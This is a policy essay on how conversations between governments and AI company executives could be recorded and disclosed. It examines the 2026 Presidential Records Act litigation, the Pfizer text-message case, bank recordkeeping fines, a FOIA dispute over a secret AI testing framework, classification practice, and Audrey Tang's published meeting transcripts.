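The president also decides which records are official. Diaries, campaign material and other purely private papers fall outside the Act. In Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*, Christopher Fonzone, a former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, writes that the president has essentially unreviewable discretion to class papers as personal. Bill Clinton kept 79 tapes of his conversations with the historian Taylor Branch, some of which reportedly recorded his side of official phone calls. He classed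 the tapes as personal, and in 2012 a judge refused to order the National Archives to reclaim them.

While in office, the president has sole custody of the records. He may destroy those he considers to have no further value, but only after getting the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives. If the Archivist thinks Congress may want them, the president has to wait 60 days, after which he can destroy them unless Congress passes a law to stop him. The safeguard is therefore publicity, which works only if the president tells the Archivist what he plans to destroy.

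Penalties are the weakest part. Staff who deliberately break the messaging rule can face discipline, and a separate criminal law covers people who destroy or remove government records. But the Act has no criminal penalty, and the Archives do not appear to have any power to pursue unlawfully removed records. Prosecutors who charged Trump in 2023 over the papers at his Florida home used laws on defence secrets and obstruction instead.

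### The Justice Department's case against the Act

On 1 April 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the whole Act unconstitutional and advised that Trump "need not further comply with its dictates". The executive branch by custom treats the office's opinions as binding.

The office argued that Congress had no power to pass the Act. Presidents had owned their papers for most of American history without interference, which the office took as evidence of this. It found no basis for the Act in Congress's powers to investigate, to spend or to pass laws "necessary and proper" for running the government. It reasoned that a law that burdens the president cannot be necessary and proper for carrying out the president's powers.

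The office also argued that the Act intrudes on the presidency, because advisers will be less candid if they expect the public to read their advice and because recordkeeping takes up staff time. It relied on *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), in which the Supreme Court told lower courts to look harder at congressional subpoenas for a president's personal papers. It considered the 1977 ruling against Nixon both wrong and inapplicable to the Act, because the earlier law dealt with one president's records in an emergency.

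Critics found a major omission in the opinion, which never mentions the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress make rules for property belonging to the United States. The omission is odd because, as Fonzone points out, the same office told Congress in 1978 that declaring a president's official papers public property was "not subject to serious challenge". Jonathan Shaub, who used to work in the office, adds in *A New Low?* (2026) that the department's lawyers could cite no authority except the opinion itself for the idea that a law may not burden the president. Shaub also accuses the office of treating preservation as if it were disclosure. The Act requires a president to keep papers, but an outgoing president can restrict access to many of them for up to 12 years.

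The government does have one respectable argument about property. The clause lets Congress regulate what the United States owns, but does not settle whether Congress can declare that the United States owns papers presidents had always treated as theirs. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge John Bates answered that the government generally has a property interest in what officials produce at work, and that the Act affects only future presidents, who take office knowing the rule. Even if he were wrong, Congress could take the papers and pay for them, as it did with Nixon's.

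For conversation disclosure, the argument about candour matters more. Bates thought the effect on advisers was minor because records stay closed for at least five years after a president leaves office, and because former presidents can still claim privilege in court. That reasoning is persuasive for a duty to keep records, but it would give little support to a law requiring publication of a president's conversations the next day, or even during the same term. A court could uphold all of the Presidential Records Act and still strike down such a law.

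### The injunction and the missing texts

The day after the opinion, White House counsel David Warrington sent staff new guidance, much of which resembled the old rules. Staff were to use official email for work, could not permanently delete emails and could not take records with them when they left. But they were to save text messages "only" if these were the sole record of a decision or government action, or contained unique information. Warrington encouraged them to write up any unique information in an email or memo.

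Historians, press-freedom campaigners and watchdog groups sued within weeks. On 20 May Bates granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the Act was likely constitutional and that the guidance on texts likely broke it. He noted that, under the two instructions, a text was no longer unique once a staff member had summarised it in a memo, so the staff member could delete it. In practice "almost no texts would ever be preserved". The Act has no exception for official messages whose content also appears elsewhere.

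The government called this a "senseless and indiscriminate" duty to retain everything, and the objection is fair for messages that only ask which room a meeting is in. Bates accepted that some texts contain nothing meaningful. But a summary is a poor substitute for the texts that do. If an executive texted an aide that a new model was dangerous, and the aide wrote in a memo only that they had "discussed safety", the warning would be missing from the record.

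Personal phones were the larger gap. The White House's technology director declared that a database archives texts sent from work phones, but did not mention texts sent from personal ones. The guidance told staff to avoid personal devices "whenever possible", which implies some use, but made no arrangement for saving what they send. The two sides disagreed about whether the guidance covered Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) by CREW, a watchdog group and one of the plaintiffs, the injunction requires officials to keep their Signal messages about work.

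The guidance also left out Trump and Vice President JD Vance. The government conceded at the hearing that what Trump creates on a personal device would typically have historical value and that White House systems would not automatically save it. Its lawyers could not promise that he would notify the Archivist before destroying records.

The injunction leaves that gap open. It took effect on 26 May and binds the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, her deputy Stephen Miller and the National Security Council, among others, according to CBS News. It does not bind Trump or Vance, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) also notes. Bates observed that many of a president's messages also reach aides, who must then preserve them. But if Altman or Zuckerberg texted Trump's own phone and no aide saw the message, Trump would have a legal duty to keep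 it, though no court order would make him do so.

### The appeal

The administration appealed, arguing only that the entire Act is unconstitutional on its face, according to American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026). American Oversight, another plaintiff, replies that the government must show either that the Act is invalid in every application or that its unconstitutional parts cannot be separated from the rest. This seems hard to show, since Congress wrote into the Act that the rest should survive if a court struck down one provision. In August, 106 members of Congress supported the challengers in a brief, as American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) reports.

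Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 16 October. Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), relying on a *New York Times* report, says the panel seemed deeply doubtful of the government's position. Justice Department lawyer John Bailey warned that a future president could use the records to embarrass a predecessor's staff. Judge Cornelia Pillard called this "such a sad and such a partisan view". Judge Patricia Millett asked how presidents had managed to get reliable advice for decades under the Act.

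The judges also asked what private ownership would mean. A president could sell the records or leave them to heirs, and Pillard suggested that a relative might sell them to a foreign adversary. Bailey answered that a former president would look after them better than a hostile successor would.

Judge Justin Walker, a Trump appointee, was more sympathetic to the government. He asked whether Congress could demand the same of the Supreme Court, and whether a foreign adversary could use AI to mine the stored records. The second question is a fair one for anybody designing a disclosure law, because a complete archive of what leaders say to AI executives would be worth stealing, and better record-keeping would make it more valuable to a thief.

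The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Whoever loses may go to the Supreme Court, as *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (Johnson, 2026) also notes. The judges' questions at oral argument on 16 October suggest that at least two of the three will side with Bates, but oral argument does not reliably predict a ruling, and it is even less useful for predicting what the Supreme Court would do.

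### Von der Leyen's messages

In April 2021 *The New York Times* reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had been exchanging texts and calls with Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, for a month. The Commission was then negotiating to buy up to 1.8 billion more doses of the company's COVID-19 vaccine. A law on AI conversations would have to capture similar exchanges, in which the head of a public executive body deals directly with the head of a company over something urgent and expensive.

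In May 2022, Matina Stevi, a journalist at the paper, asked for all the text messages between the two since 1 January 2021. The Commission replied that it did not have them. Under its internal rules, staff register a document only if it contains important information that is not short-lived, or if it may require action or follow-up. The Commission argued that the texts did not qualify. This was hard for outsiders to check, because only the people who had chosen not to keep the messages could judge whether they mattered.

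The EU's General Court annulled the refusal on 14 May 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Access to documents* (2025) explains that judges normally presume an institution is telling the truth when it says a document does not exist. Stevi and her newspaper overcame the presumption with consistent evidence that the two leaders had exchanged messages. The Commission then had to explain credibly why it could not find them.

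The Commission could not do so. Its answers rested on assumptions or kept changing. It did not say in detail what searches it had made or where. It left unclear whether the texts had been deleted, by hand or automatically, and whether von der Leyen had changed phones. Nor did it plausibly explain why it thought messages about buying vaccines contained nothing important enough to keep.

The judgment was narrower than the headlines suggested. The court relied on the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It did not order the Commission to produce the texts or rule on when officials must preserve text messages in general. In *Text Messages, Transparency, and the Rule of Law* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Alberto Alemanno argues that this left the Commission and its president largely without consequences. He expected better working methods but no disclosure to Stevi,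 and his prediction about disclosure held up well.

The Commission did not appeal and promised a new decision with a fuller explanation. According to press accounts of that decision, which came in July, von der Leyen's chief of staff had looked at the messages in 2021 and concluded that they only arranged calls. Von der Leyen had since replaced her phone, and nobody had transferred the old data. If the messages did only arrange calls, the two leaders discussed the contract on those calls, and a rule that saved every text would still have missed what they said.

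That month, von der Leyen survived a no-confidence vote that her opponents had called partly over the messages. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, opened an inquiry into another lost message, from French president Emmanuel Macron about a trade deal. The Commission said that a disappearing-message setting had deleted it. An earlier Ombudsman had advised that the decision to keep a message should depend on its content, not its medium, but such settings delete messages before anyone has made that decision.

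### Banks and their phones

Private firms can also be required to keep conversations, as American securities firms have been for decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep all written communications relating to their business for at least three years, whatever device or app their staff use. Brokers must store these records in a way that prevents or reveals later changes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, also requires some dealers to record phone calls that lead to trades. EU rules cover more spoken conversations. Investment firms must record calls about client orders and may write minutes of face-to-face conversations with clients.

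Staff widely broke the American rules by using their own phones. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business admitted that its employees had for years discussed business by personal text, WhatsApp and private email, and that it had not kept the messages. These employees included managers responsible for ensuring that others followed the rules. The SEC said the missing messages had deprived it of evidence in other investigations, sometimes permanently. JPMorgan paid the two regulators $200 million, about 0.4% of the bank's profit that year.

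The SEC then asked other firms to collect messages from the personal phones of a sample of senior staff, and found the same practice at almost all of them. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the two agencies about $1.8 billion. By early 2025 the agencies had imposed penalties totalling well over $3 billion on more than 100 firms.

These penalties made firms take the problem seriously, though we can't tell from them how many bankers stopped texting. Firms bought software to archive messages, banned certain apps and docked the pay of some offenders. The SEC also rewarded honesty by not fining Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that reported its own violations in 2024. Two of the SEC's commissioners still objected that the agency seemed to expect perfect compliance, which no firm could achieve while its employees carried private phones. That is a reasonable objection to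 very large fines for small lapses, but a much weaker objection to the duty to keep records.

An AI law could copy much of this by requiring frontier AI companies to keep records of executives' messages and calls with officials, and by letting a regulator inspect a sample of those executives' phones. The bank rules require firms to keep records for regulators but don't require them to publish those records, so a similar duty would avoid many of the objections about privacy and free association that a duty to publish would raise.

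No comparable duty seems to apply to frontier AI companies today. They mainly have to preserve messages when they expect a lawsuit, and even then companies don't always comply. For years, including while it faced antitrust litigation, Google let many internal chats disappear after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them. In 2023 a federal judge in a case brought by the games company Epic found that Google had not done enough to save the chats, and told jurors they could assume the lost ones would have hurt Google's case.

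Nixon's taping system recorded conversations automatically, and the weak step was storage. One tape has a long gap, and Congress had to pass a statute to stop him from taking the tapes to California. In the White House in 2026, guidance that let staff discard texts weakened capture, and the lack of any effective penalty for a president made this harder to correct. With von der Leyen's messages, the first failure was in deciding what was official, which her own chief of staff did, and the second was in storage, when she changed phones. The banks had a clear duty to keep records and broad definitions of what counted, but they failed to capture messages. Their regulators found out because they could ask to see the phones.

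## Releasing the record, and refusing for security or frank advice

A government can record a conversation without ever releasing the record. In the United States, the main way to obtain such a record is through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to answer. It can withhold material only under nine exemptions, and it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If the requester sues, the agency must justify its refusal to a judge.

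FOIA requires less of officials than mandatory disclosure of conversations would. Under FOIA, they don't have to create records or publish ones nobody has requested, and a company's own notes of a meeting stay private unless an agency obtains them. But any disclosure law would need exceptions for security and frank advice, and its drafters would probably start from those in FOIA. A lawsuit over the government's rules for reviewing AI models shows how broadly officials try to interpret these exceptions.

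### The request for the AI framework

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. The government would get up to 30 days of exclusive access to the most capable models before release, and selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. The White House finished the framework by the start of August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that just because a document is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that companies saw the final text at a meeting but could not scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely largely on memory.

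On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (which coordinates cyber policy for the president), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that had imposed the export controls on Anthropic. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies taking part. It asked for the same records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and fix software flaws. It did not ask for the classified tests that determine which models the framework covers.

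Federal agencies must decide within ten days whether to expedite a request. The cyber director's office wrote on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office wanted the group to submit its request another way. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau didn't answer, and the group sued on 1 September.

The group asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of records by the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) cited earlier cases, including ones about the census and a president's impeachment, in which judges set such deadlines because the records would otherwise come too late to matter. It argued that Congress would soon vote on legal protections GOLD EAGLE depended on, and that new models were already going through a review whose rules outsiders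 could not examine.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them.

Twelve weeks is quick for FOIA, and a requester without lawyers would probably still be waiting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 requests in a quarter when 13 new ones arrived.

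### Thirty records and four exemptions

The office sent its letter with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives a reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index record by record.

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
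| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The 28 messages are the closest example here of what a conversation disclosure law would cover, because they contain what officials told AI companies.

Exemption 1 covers records that an executive order allows the government to keep secret for defence or foreign policy, provided officials have classified them properly. The office wrote that release could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, or with the June order, which classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models but not the framework. Later classification could lawfully explain the discrepancy, because classification rules let an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, if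 a senior official oversees the decision document by document. If that happened here, a judge should want to know what had become dangerous since August.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires an agency to withhold. The office relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to warn the government about cyber threats, partly by exempting their warnings from disclosure under FOIA. That protection applies to threat indicators and defensive measures shared under the Act. Neither a framework the government wrote itself nor a list of approved customers obviously fits either category. GOLD EAGLE also depends on the Act, and the group wanted to show Congress the withheld records before Congress voted on renewing it.

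Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The office said the names of trusted partners came from customer lists that companies had given it in confidence. This is the office's most plausible claim, but it would not justify withholding any criteria for choosing partners that appear in the messages.

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The office invoked three privileges under it, for presidential communications, deliberation and a lawyer's advice to a client. These seem to fit the draft executive order well because, according to the index, it contains a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. They fit the framework much less well, because it was complete and the White House had already gone over it with companies. In *Department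 of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from outsiders pursuing their own interests as communications within an agency. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), it held that the exemption does not cover a final decision or the rules an agency actually applies.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also filed a request for the framework. He told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the framework "do not have executive privilege". That claim is too broad, because an agency can hold a document that contains the president's own communications. But it is a fair objection to treating a programme's finished rules as advice.

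The office also claimed that it could not reasonably separate any passage of the seven pages for release. This is hard to believe, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August had already described several of the framework's terms, such as storing models in high-security environments, logging who uses them and excluding open models. The public executive order sets out others.

### What a judge can do with the index

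A Vaughn index is an agency's itemised list of what it is withholding, with each part matched to an exemption. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which a law professor sought reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. The government had claimed exemptions for all of them. The appeals court in Washington required agencies to provide the itemised list because the requester could not argue about documents he had never seen.

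A requester can challenge each entry in the index. The agency normally answers with sworn statements from officials and asks the judge to rule without a trial. The judge decides the matter afresh, and the agency must prove that it may withhold the records. If the statements are vague, the judge can demand more specific ones, read the documents privately, or order the agency to release all or part of them. Protect Democracy could also question whether the agency searched adequately, because the index lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, which is strange if companies have joined the programme.

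Judges have been able to review whether the government properly classified a record since 1974. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that they could not, and Congress changed the law over President Gerald Ford's veto. Judges seldom use this power to overrule the government, since few feel able to contradict an intelligence official about what an enemy might learn. So Exemption 1 is the office's best hope of keeping the framework secret, even though the facts supporting the claim look weak.

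Courts are more confident about privilege. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026) concerns a Justice Department memo on the legality of lethal strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs. In September, Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, held that the presidential communications privilege might cover the entire memo, but that the government could have waived it by sharing the memo beyond the president's inner circle. He ordered officials to tell him privately who had received it. They objected that this would violate the separation of powers, and in October he called their arguments "baseless". A judge in Washington would not have to follow his ruling, but the same question would be awkward for the White House because it showed the framework to AI companies.

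No court appears to have ruled on the 30 records by early December 2026. If one does, the framework seems the most likely of them to be released, at least in part, and the draft order the least likely.

### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress have fared no better than the public. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that it had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its findings. His letter asked that the centre be free to publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Publication can also serve security. Budd pointed out that the centre's public reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

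In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked six senior officials nine questions, including what standards the government uses to restrict a model, which laws it relies on, who decides, and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials record their informal requests for changes to a model, which is directly relevant to private conversations. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

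Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal went further in an October letter. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, first reported the letter, and 李, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, described its contents in Chinese. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that a draft from May had required a 60-day government review of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with limited users, and would have let the government block a release. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the scheme became voluntary. Then Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly took their concerns to Trump, and the testing period shrank from 90 days to 30.

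The two senators asked for records of the meetings and communications between companies and officials, the successive drafts, and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire, all by 19 October. The draft order in the Vaughn index dates from 24 May, within the weeks when the companies are said to have won these changes. Comparing it with the signed version would show what changed, but only a record of the conversations would show who asked for the changes and what reasons they gave.

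None of these senators appears to have received a substantive public answer by early December, though officials may have briefed some of them in private. A coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in September argued that Congress needed full access to the framework to write a law on frontier AI. Individual members can't compel an answer. Under FOIA, the exemptions don't justify withholding information from Congress, but the executive branch interprets "Congress" here to mean committee chairs, who can also issue subpoenas. From January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees in any chamber they control.

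### The case for frank advice

The deliberative process privilege assumes that officials give worse advice if they expect outsiders to read it. It protects material written before a decision as part of the debate over what to decide. A memo urging the cyber director to reject a company's safety tests would qualify, but the test results usually would not, because the privilege generally doesn't cover facts. Courts also say that publishing early drafts can mislead people into thinking the government acted for reasons it didn't.

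The worry about frank advice is reasonable. A junior analyst who thinks a powerful company is careless may say so more gently if the company's lawyers will be reading the memo next week. Officials also need to be able to suggest a bad idea and then drop it.

Executive privilege, the president's own version, has a firmer basis in the Constitution. The leading case is *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which a prosecutor wanted tapes for a criminal trial. The Supreme Court accepted that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". It therefore presumed that a president's conversations were confidential, but weighed that confidentiality against the need for the evidence. The Court ruled unanimously for the prosecutor, who needed specific recordings for a specific trial, while Nixon had made only a general claim of confidentiality, with no military or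 diplomatic secrets at stake.

The Court also doubted that advisers would become less candid because of the rare chance that a criminal court might want their words. That reasoning counts against conversation disclosure, because a law that published every talk between presidents and AI executives would make exposure routine. The public's general wish to know is also a weaker interest than a criminal court's need for specific evidence. Congress could improve the law's chances in court by limiting it to certain subjects or by letting a judge weigh the competing interests. FOIA does not allow such weighing, because a requester's need for a privileged document makes no difference under Exemption 5. Since 2016, however, agencies have had to foresee some actual harm from releasing such a document in order to withhold it.

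The privilege is also much stronger for talk among officials than for talk with companies. An adviser is supposed to serve the president's interests, whereas Zuckerberg had his own interests in the discussion of the AI pledge. Courts have left some room for presidents to consult outsiders in private, so the question is not settled. But the reasoning in *Klamath* suggests that a chief executive who asks an official for something has a weak claim to the legal protection given to a civil servant's memo.

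Critics reply that the people who invoke the privilege are often the ones the record would embarrass. In 2014 a divided appeals court let the CIA withhold one volume of its internal history of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, because the volume was a draft. The draft was about 30 years old and the events more than 50. Congress then ended the deliberative process privilege for records older than 25 years, and the CIA released the volume in 2016. The release does not seem to have greatly harmed the agency's deliberations.

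In a smaller example, the legal group Democracy Forward (2026) obtained screenshots of the Signal app from the phones of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and an aide. The government left some group chat names visible, such as "Iran/Ukraine Planning", and blacked out others under the deliberative process privilege. A chat's name could reveal what officials were considering, but it rarely contains advice. A privilege interpreted this broadly would be dangerous in a disclosure law, because an official could apply it to nearly any sentence in a transcript.

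### What a transcript could give away

The national security objection is far stronger for conversations than it appears in the dispute over the framework. People talk more loosely than they write, and in an hour a president, an intelligence chief and the head of a frontier AI company could discuss several things that an adversary would want to know.

Intelligence sources are the easiest to expose. An official might warn an executive that foreign spies had entered the company's network, and the wording alone could reveal that the United States was reading the spies' messages or had recruited one of them. In 2017 Trump reportedly told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot in enough detail that American officials feared Russia could work out which ally had supplied the information. Allies would share less intelligence with the United States if they expected conversations about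 it to be published.

Unpatched software flaws endanger many more people, but for a shorter time. An executive might tell the cyber director that a model had found a way into software that hospitals use. In April 2017 hackers published an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, yet in May criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and computers in some 150 countries. Publishing a flaw on the day of the conversation, before a fix was available, would be worse.

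A transcript might also describe a model's dangerous abilities. Companies' safety reports often include general statements about these already, such as that a model can help with biological weapons. The harm comes from details such as which questions the model answers, which step of the work it makes easier, or what wording gets past its safeguards. Discussing the tests themselves also carries some risk, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them.

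Military plans are the clearest case for refusing release on security grounds. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the timing of air strikes on Yemen to a Signal group that mistakenly included a journalist. The journalist waited until after the strikes to publish. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that sending such details over Signal had put the mission and its pilots at risk. As AI companies sell more to the armed forces, their executives will hear more of this kind of information.

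Remarks that are harmless on their own can also be revealing in combination. If transcripts showed that one company's head had met the same intelligence official three times in a week, and a passage was missing from each, a foreign analyst could guess a good deal. Courts have accepted versions of this mosaic argument, but it could be used to justify withholding any fact, because any fact might be revealing when combined with others.

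These risks rule out live broadcasts of meetings in which security might come up, because nobody can retract what viewers have already heard, but the text can still be published after someone has checked it.

### Dangerous or merely embarrassing

Some sentences in a transcript might help a reader do harm, while others might only make the reader think worse of the speaker. The export controls on Anthropic's models involved the first kind. The five senators wrote that the government's secret concern turned out to be "a narrow jailbreak finding", meaning a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Publishing the trick while it still worked would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

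Most of the record of the government's reasons for cutting off every customer over a narrow finding, and of the 18 days of talks that followed, could probably have been published without helping an attacker. Huang's reported challenge to Amodei at the White House lunch was awkward for both men, but publishing it would not have helped an enemy either.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, applied much the same distinction to the framework. He told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Judging from the leaks, the details most worth hiding seem to be where the government will store the models and who can access them. Other leaked details look embarrassing, such as one source's claim to Axios that the government had barely defined which models the framework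 covers and was relying on companies to recognise one when they built it.

Some frank advice is also sensitive for security reasons. In 2011 the American ambassador to Mexico resigned after WikiLeaks published a cable in which he had criticised the Mexican army. His remarks damaged a relationship that both countries needed, though they contained nothing useful for an attack. A disclosure law could let officials withhold such remarks about foreign governments for a limited time. Extending the same protection to remarks about companies would defeat much of the law's purpose.

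### How officials classify, and how often they shouldn't

Congress has left most classification rules to the president. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, lets designated officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls. The information must fall within a listed subject, such as military plans, intelligence sources or the weaknesses of critical systems. The official must also be able to identify the damage that disclosure could cause. Information is classified as Confidential if disclosure is expected to cause "damage", Secret if it is expected to cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage".

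Most classified documents are classified because they repeat information that was already classified. Anyone who uses a classified fact in a new document has to carry over its marking, so a transcript of a meeting would take on the markings of any classified information discussed in it. But an executive's own knowledge of a model is generally not classified, and two chief executives could discuss it without breaking any secrecy rule.

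The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment, but there is much evidence that they do. Erwin Griswold, as solicitor general, argued in 1971 that newspapers should not print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication, and that in his experience officials who classified documents were mainly concerned with embarrassment. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he read for it should not have been classified.

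These are the impressions of experienced people, not measurements. Better evidence comes from the panel that hears appeals against refusals to declassify, whose members are themselves senior officials from the main security agencies. In its first two decades, the panel released all or part of what had been withheld in roughly three-quarters of the documents it decided. That rate can't be applied to all secrets, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal and many of the documents were old. In 2022 Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, told two senators that failings in the classification system were harming national security by making it harder to share information.

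Incentives explain much of this. An official can lose a career or go to prison for revealing a real secret, but is almost never penalized for classifying a harmless document.

Courts can make the problem worse by trusting the official account. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a bomber crash from three widows who had sued over the deaths. The bomber had been testing secret equipment, but when the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the equipment. In 2005 an appeals court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that even mundane details of the flight might have been sensitive at the time. That is possible, but the Supreme Court never looked at the report, so it could not have known whether the details were sensitive.

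An AI disclosure law should not let the people in a conversation make the final decision on whether it is too dangerous to publish. Someone with a security clearance and no stake in the discussion would have to read the disputed passages.

### The office that holds the record

A request can fail even when no exemption applies, because FOIA covers only agencies. The Supreme Court has excluded the president's immediate staff and any White House unit whose sole function is to advise and assist the president. FOIA therefore does not cover the White House Office, where the chief of staff works, and an appeals court ruled in 1996 that it does not cover the National Security Council. It does cover the cyber director's office and the science office. According to the Office of the National Cyber Director's *FOIA and Legal* page, that office does not process requests for the White House Office.

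The case that drew this line, *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), concerned transcripts of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls. He had his secretaries listen in and type up what people said, first as Nixon's national security adviser and then as secretary of state. Before leaving office, he moved the transcripts out of the State Department and gave them to the Library of Congress, with tight limits on access. The Supreme Court held that the transcripts from his time as the president's adviser were not agency records, even when he kept them in his State Department office, and that the department was not withholding the later ones, because it no longer had them. In 2004 the National Archives opened about 20,000 pages of the transcripts, some of them 35 years old.

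The public can lose access even to a meeting register in this way. In 2013 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the Secret Service's logs of visitors to the president's staff were not agency records, although the Secret Service is an agency. Logs of visitors to the science office remained open to requests. A requester can therefore ask for the entry if Altman visits the science adviser in that role, but the public sees the entry for a visit to the chief of staff only if the president chooses to publish it.

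The AP reported on 8 November 2026 that officials at the federal testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, is still part of the Commerce Department, so its emails and test reports remain agency records. If the centre sends a copy to the White House, the original stays subject to FOIA.

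Under the new arrangement, public access depends on which White House office receives the reports. If it is the cyber director's office or the science office, requesters can seek the records from both that office and the centre. If it is the National Security Council or the chief of staff's team, whatever those officials write about the centre's findings falls under the Presidential Records Act, which keeps it from the public for years. The government could also claim that reports the president's advisers had asked for are presidential communications, and withhold the centre's own copies under Exemption 5. If a researcher telephones the White House to say that a model has failed a safety test, there may be no record to request.

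## Meetings held in the open, in Taiwan and under US law

As Taiwan's digital minister from 2016, Audrey Tang released transcripts of the meetings she chaired and of her talks with lobbyists and journalists, without waiting for requests. This is the closest working example of conversation disclosure, but it was voluntary. The US Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 is compulsory, so it is a better guide to how officials behave when a law opens their meetings.

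### Tang's procedure

Tang is a programmer who came to politics through the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when students occupied Taiwan's legislature to protest a trade pact with China. She helped build the network that broadcast and transcribed the debates inside. When the government offered her a cabinet post two years later, she made openness a condition of accepting, according to *Digital minister ensures ‘radical transparency’ in Taiwan*.

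Anyone could book 40 minutes with Tang on a Wednesday if they agreed to let her publish the conversation. Her office recorded the meeting and transcribed it in full. Participants then had about ten days to edit the transcript, or ten working days for internal government meetings, before Tang put it online under a licence that let anyone copy it freely. She told Taiwan Business TOPICS in *Taiwan’s Digital Minister on the New Economy* (2020) that the rule covered every second of every meeting she conducted, including that interview.

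Taiwan's freedom of information law normally keeps material from policy drafting confidential, but it allows disclosure for the public good. In an interview on SayIt, the website that holds her transcripts, Tang said she relied on this clause to publish everything from the internal meetings she chaired. In one set of meetings, which touched on military service and tax breaks, officials from all the ministries involved agreed to publication before the government had chosen a policy.

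By Tang's undated count on SayIt, she had talked with 4,700 people in more than 1,000 meetings, and the transcripts contained over 200,000 speeches. A "speech" is one person's turn to talk, which may be a single word, and meetings averaged up to 200 of them.

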